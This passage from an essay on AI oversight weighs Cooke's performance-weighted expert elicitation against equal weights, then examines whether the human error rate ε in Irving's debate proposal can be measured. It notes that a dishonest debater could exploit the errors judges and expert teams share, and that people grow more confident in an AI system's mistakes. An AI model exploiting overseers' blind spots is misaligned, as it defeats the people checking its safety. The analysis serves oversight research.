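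Statistical accuracy affects the weights far more than information does because it varies so much. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Fewer than a third of the experts in these studies were statistically accurate, according to Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation*, so credentials alone were a poor guide to whose ranges to trust.

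Analysts rarely find out the answers to the target questions, so they can't easily test whether these weights help with them. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when researchers scored both on the seed questions, but this result is biased towards performance weights because the same questions had determined them. Researchers therefore set the weights with some of the seed questions and test them on the others.

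Robert Clemen was the first to test performance weights on questions that hadn't been used to set them, leaving out one question at a time. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng applied the same test to larger collections of studies and found that performance weights did worse on new questions than on the ones used to set them. Performance weights still beat equal weights in their first analysis, of 28 studies, but there was no significant difference in their second, of 40 studies.

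Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. When a question is left out, the experts who did badly on it gain weight, and the test then scores the new combination on that question. They also note that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from published ones. In their own test, they set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tried every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times.

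Cooke invented the method, but the result seems solid if narrow ranges count as an advantage. On new questions, the performance-weighted forecasts were only about 75% as statistically accurate as the equally weighted ones but twice as informative, so they scored higher on the product of the two. Equal weights might be better for a client who mainly wants to avoid being confidently wrong about an AI system's safety.

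Performance weights also seem to improve single best guesses. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) took the median of each combined distribution as the prediction. This improved predictions over averaging the experts' medians by 43% with performance weights and by 29% with equal weights. Most of the gain thus came from asking experts for ranges and combining their distributions, which requires no seed questions.

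These tests show that performance carries over from some seed questions to others in the same field, but they can't show that it carries over to the target questions, which may differ from the seed questions because nobody has been able to answer them.

One advantage of seed questions over ordinary gold questions is that their answers can lie in the future. A client could ask reviewers of AI safety research to predict the result of an experiment before anyone runs it. The reviewers couldn't look up the answer or pass it to each other, and a chatbot wouldn't have seen it. But the recent studies had only 7 to 17 seed questions each, which is few for comparing individual experts. Hanea and Nane also call the method "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. It is better suited to a small panel of safety reviewers than to thousands of crowdworkers.

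### Whether anyone can measure ε

The same difficulty arises in Geoffrey Irving's proposal for debate, which assumes that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving asks for assumptions about people that are sensible in advance and that experiments can verify. Wei Dai objected that experiments cannot verify ε, because many of the questions in a debate have no answer key.

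One of Irving's two replies was that a more expert team with more time can sometimes produce better answers. If developers also know which distribution of questions ε refers to, they can draw a sample from it and compare the ordinary judges' answers with the team's. Irving admits that knowing the distribution is hard. If the team is always right and the judges agree with it on 299 sampled questions in a row, the developers can be 95% confident that the judges' error rate is below 1%.

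The team may share the judges' errors. Suppose the judges are wrong on 5% of questions, and the team corrects three-fifths of these errors, repeats the rest and makes no new ones. Comparing the judges' answers with the team's then gives an error rate of 3%, however large the sample. The comparison misses the errors on the other 2% of questions, which are the hardest to correct, and a dishonest debater would have good reason to look for them.

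Recchia and colleagues' results also suggest that more time doesn't always produce better answers. Their participants became more confident in the AI system's mistakes after 20 minutes of research, so a team that starts from the system's answer might spend a week growing more confident in the same error. The team should therefore work without seeing that answer, but this may not be enough when the question is whether an AI system is safe, because the team can easily guess what the system would say about itself.

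Irving's other reply was to raise ε until the method stops making useful progress on the task and then lower it slightly, instead of choosing ε by what is safe. A larger ε protects against more human errors but also lets the opposing debater overrule more correct answers, so more true claims lose. In the earlier example, 66 of 99 research papers support a claim that needs a majority, so the opponent has to overturn 17 answers to defeat it. If the questions about these papers are the whole distribution and most useful claims have a similar margin, developers could raise ε to about 17%.

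This gives developers as much protection as their resources allow, but it doesn't show whether the protection is enough. If people are wrong on 20% of the questions, an ε of 17% is unsafe even if the work is going well. Irving concedes that the option "isn't amazing", but expects that developers will have to set many safety parameters this way.

The two replies are more useful together. Suppose the comparison with an expert team puts the judges' error rate at 3%, and the task can tolerate an ε of 17%. The assumption then fails only if judges and team share errors on more than 14% of the questions. Developers can get some idea of how likely that is from sandwiching experiments, by counting how often expert teams make the same mistakes as ordinary judges on questions with known answers. That count also comes from checkable questions and may not carry over to the others, but a margin of 14 percentage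 points leaves room for a large error in it.
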